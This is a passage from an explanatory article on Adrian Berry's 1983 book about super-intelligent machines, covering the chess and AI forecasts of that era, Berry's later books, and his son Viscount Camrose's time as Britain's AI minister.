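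Berry also quoted three scientists who had written "recently" in the IBM Journal of Research and Development that such a machine would have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. The phrase matches one that Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw published in that journal in 1958. Berry therefore seems to have answered a complaint about old, over-confident forecasts by quoting a thirty-year-old forecast by two of the men Weizenbaum had mocked for such forecasts.

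He was right that the machines would keep improving. A program beat a grandmaster in a tournament before the end of 1988, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could only play chess, much as Macphee would have expected, and nobody adapted it to manage human affairs. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, fits Berry's description. It started with only the rules, taught itself by playing against itself and beat one of the strongest conventional programs, though it too was confined to board games.

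### Berry's later books and his son

Berry went on publishing for more than a decade, mostly about general science and space. *Berry, Adrian M*, a reference entry, lists books including *Ice with Your Evolution* (1986) and *Harrap's Book of Scientific Anecdotes* (1989), and none of the later titles suggests a second book on computers. If he returned to his 1983 forecasts, it was most likely in *The Next 500 Years* (1995). A description of the American edition, Berry (1996), in *The next 500 years*, presents it as a wide-ranging look at life over the next five centuries and does not mention machine intelligence. A teacher who read it for a college seminar, in Doug's Library's *The Next 500 Years*, found some of the predictions interesting and the politics sour and intrusive. The SF Encyclopedia makes a similar complaint about *The Giant Leap* (1999), his book on travel to the stars, which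 it sees as containing a libertarian tract. Neither account of *The Next 500 Years* shows whether Berry repeated, revised or dropped what he had said in 1983.

The best-documented reader of *The Super-Intelligent Machine* is Adrian Berry's son Jonathan, who inherited the title Viscount Camrose from his father. He was Britain's minister for AI in the autumn of 2023, shortly before the government held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He told Fraser, in *Why Britain's AI minister isn't a tech bro*, that he had been interested in AI since he was quite a small boy and must have read his father's book at about 11. He was slightly older than that, since he turned 13 in February 1983, the year the book appeared. He also remembered that he and his father both loved *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which makes it more likely that Adrian Berry took his subtitle from the film. As a boy, he was fascinated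 by HAL 9000, the ship's computer, and how it did things none of the humans expected, such as reading lips.

As minister he called himself an "optimistic realist". He told Fraser that AI able to match or surpass people at intellectual tasks was a very serious risk, but that he, like most people, believed it was solvable. The trick, he said, was to find ways for AI systems to keep aligning their goals with human needs. He did not credit the book for any of this, and he had since taken AI courses at two universities.

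### The forecasts in late 2026

Most of the dates from this period were too early. By December 2026 AI systems outperformed people at a long and growing list of intellectual tasks, but not yet at every one, as Good's definition requires. Good's 1978 guess was nearly half a century out, and Moravec's date of 2010 had also long passed. Harris wrote in The Spectator that within ten years people would be able to ask a database by telephone when Napoleon was born and hear it ask which Napoleon they meant, but ordinary users had nothing like it until the 2010s. Mowforth's more ambitious hope, that people would load whole books into a computer and question them, took until the 2020s. By 2023 the younger Berry was using ChatGPT to summarise the Online Safety Bill. Sinclair's hardware forecast was more accurate. By 2000, which was within the range he gave for a machine as complex as the brain, the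 American supercomputer ASCI White had about 50 trillion bits of memory, several for each connection he counted in a brain, though it was no more intelligent than its predecessors. Sinclair's forecast that machines would surpass people in "decades, not centuries" is still open after four decades, and it looks far more plausible now than it did to Macphee.
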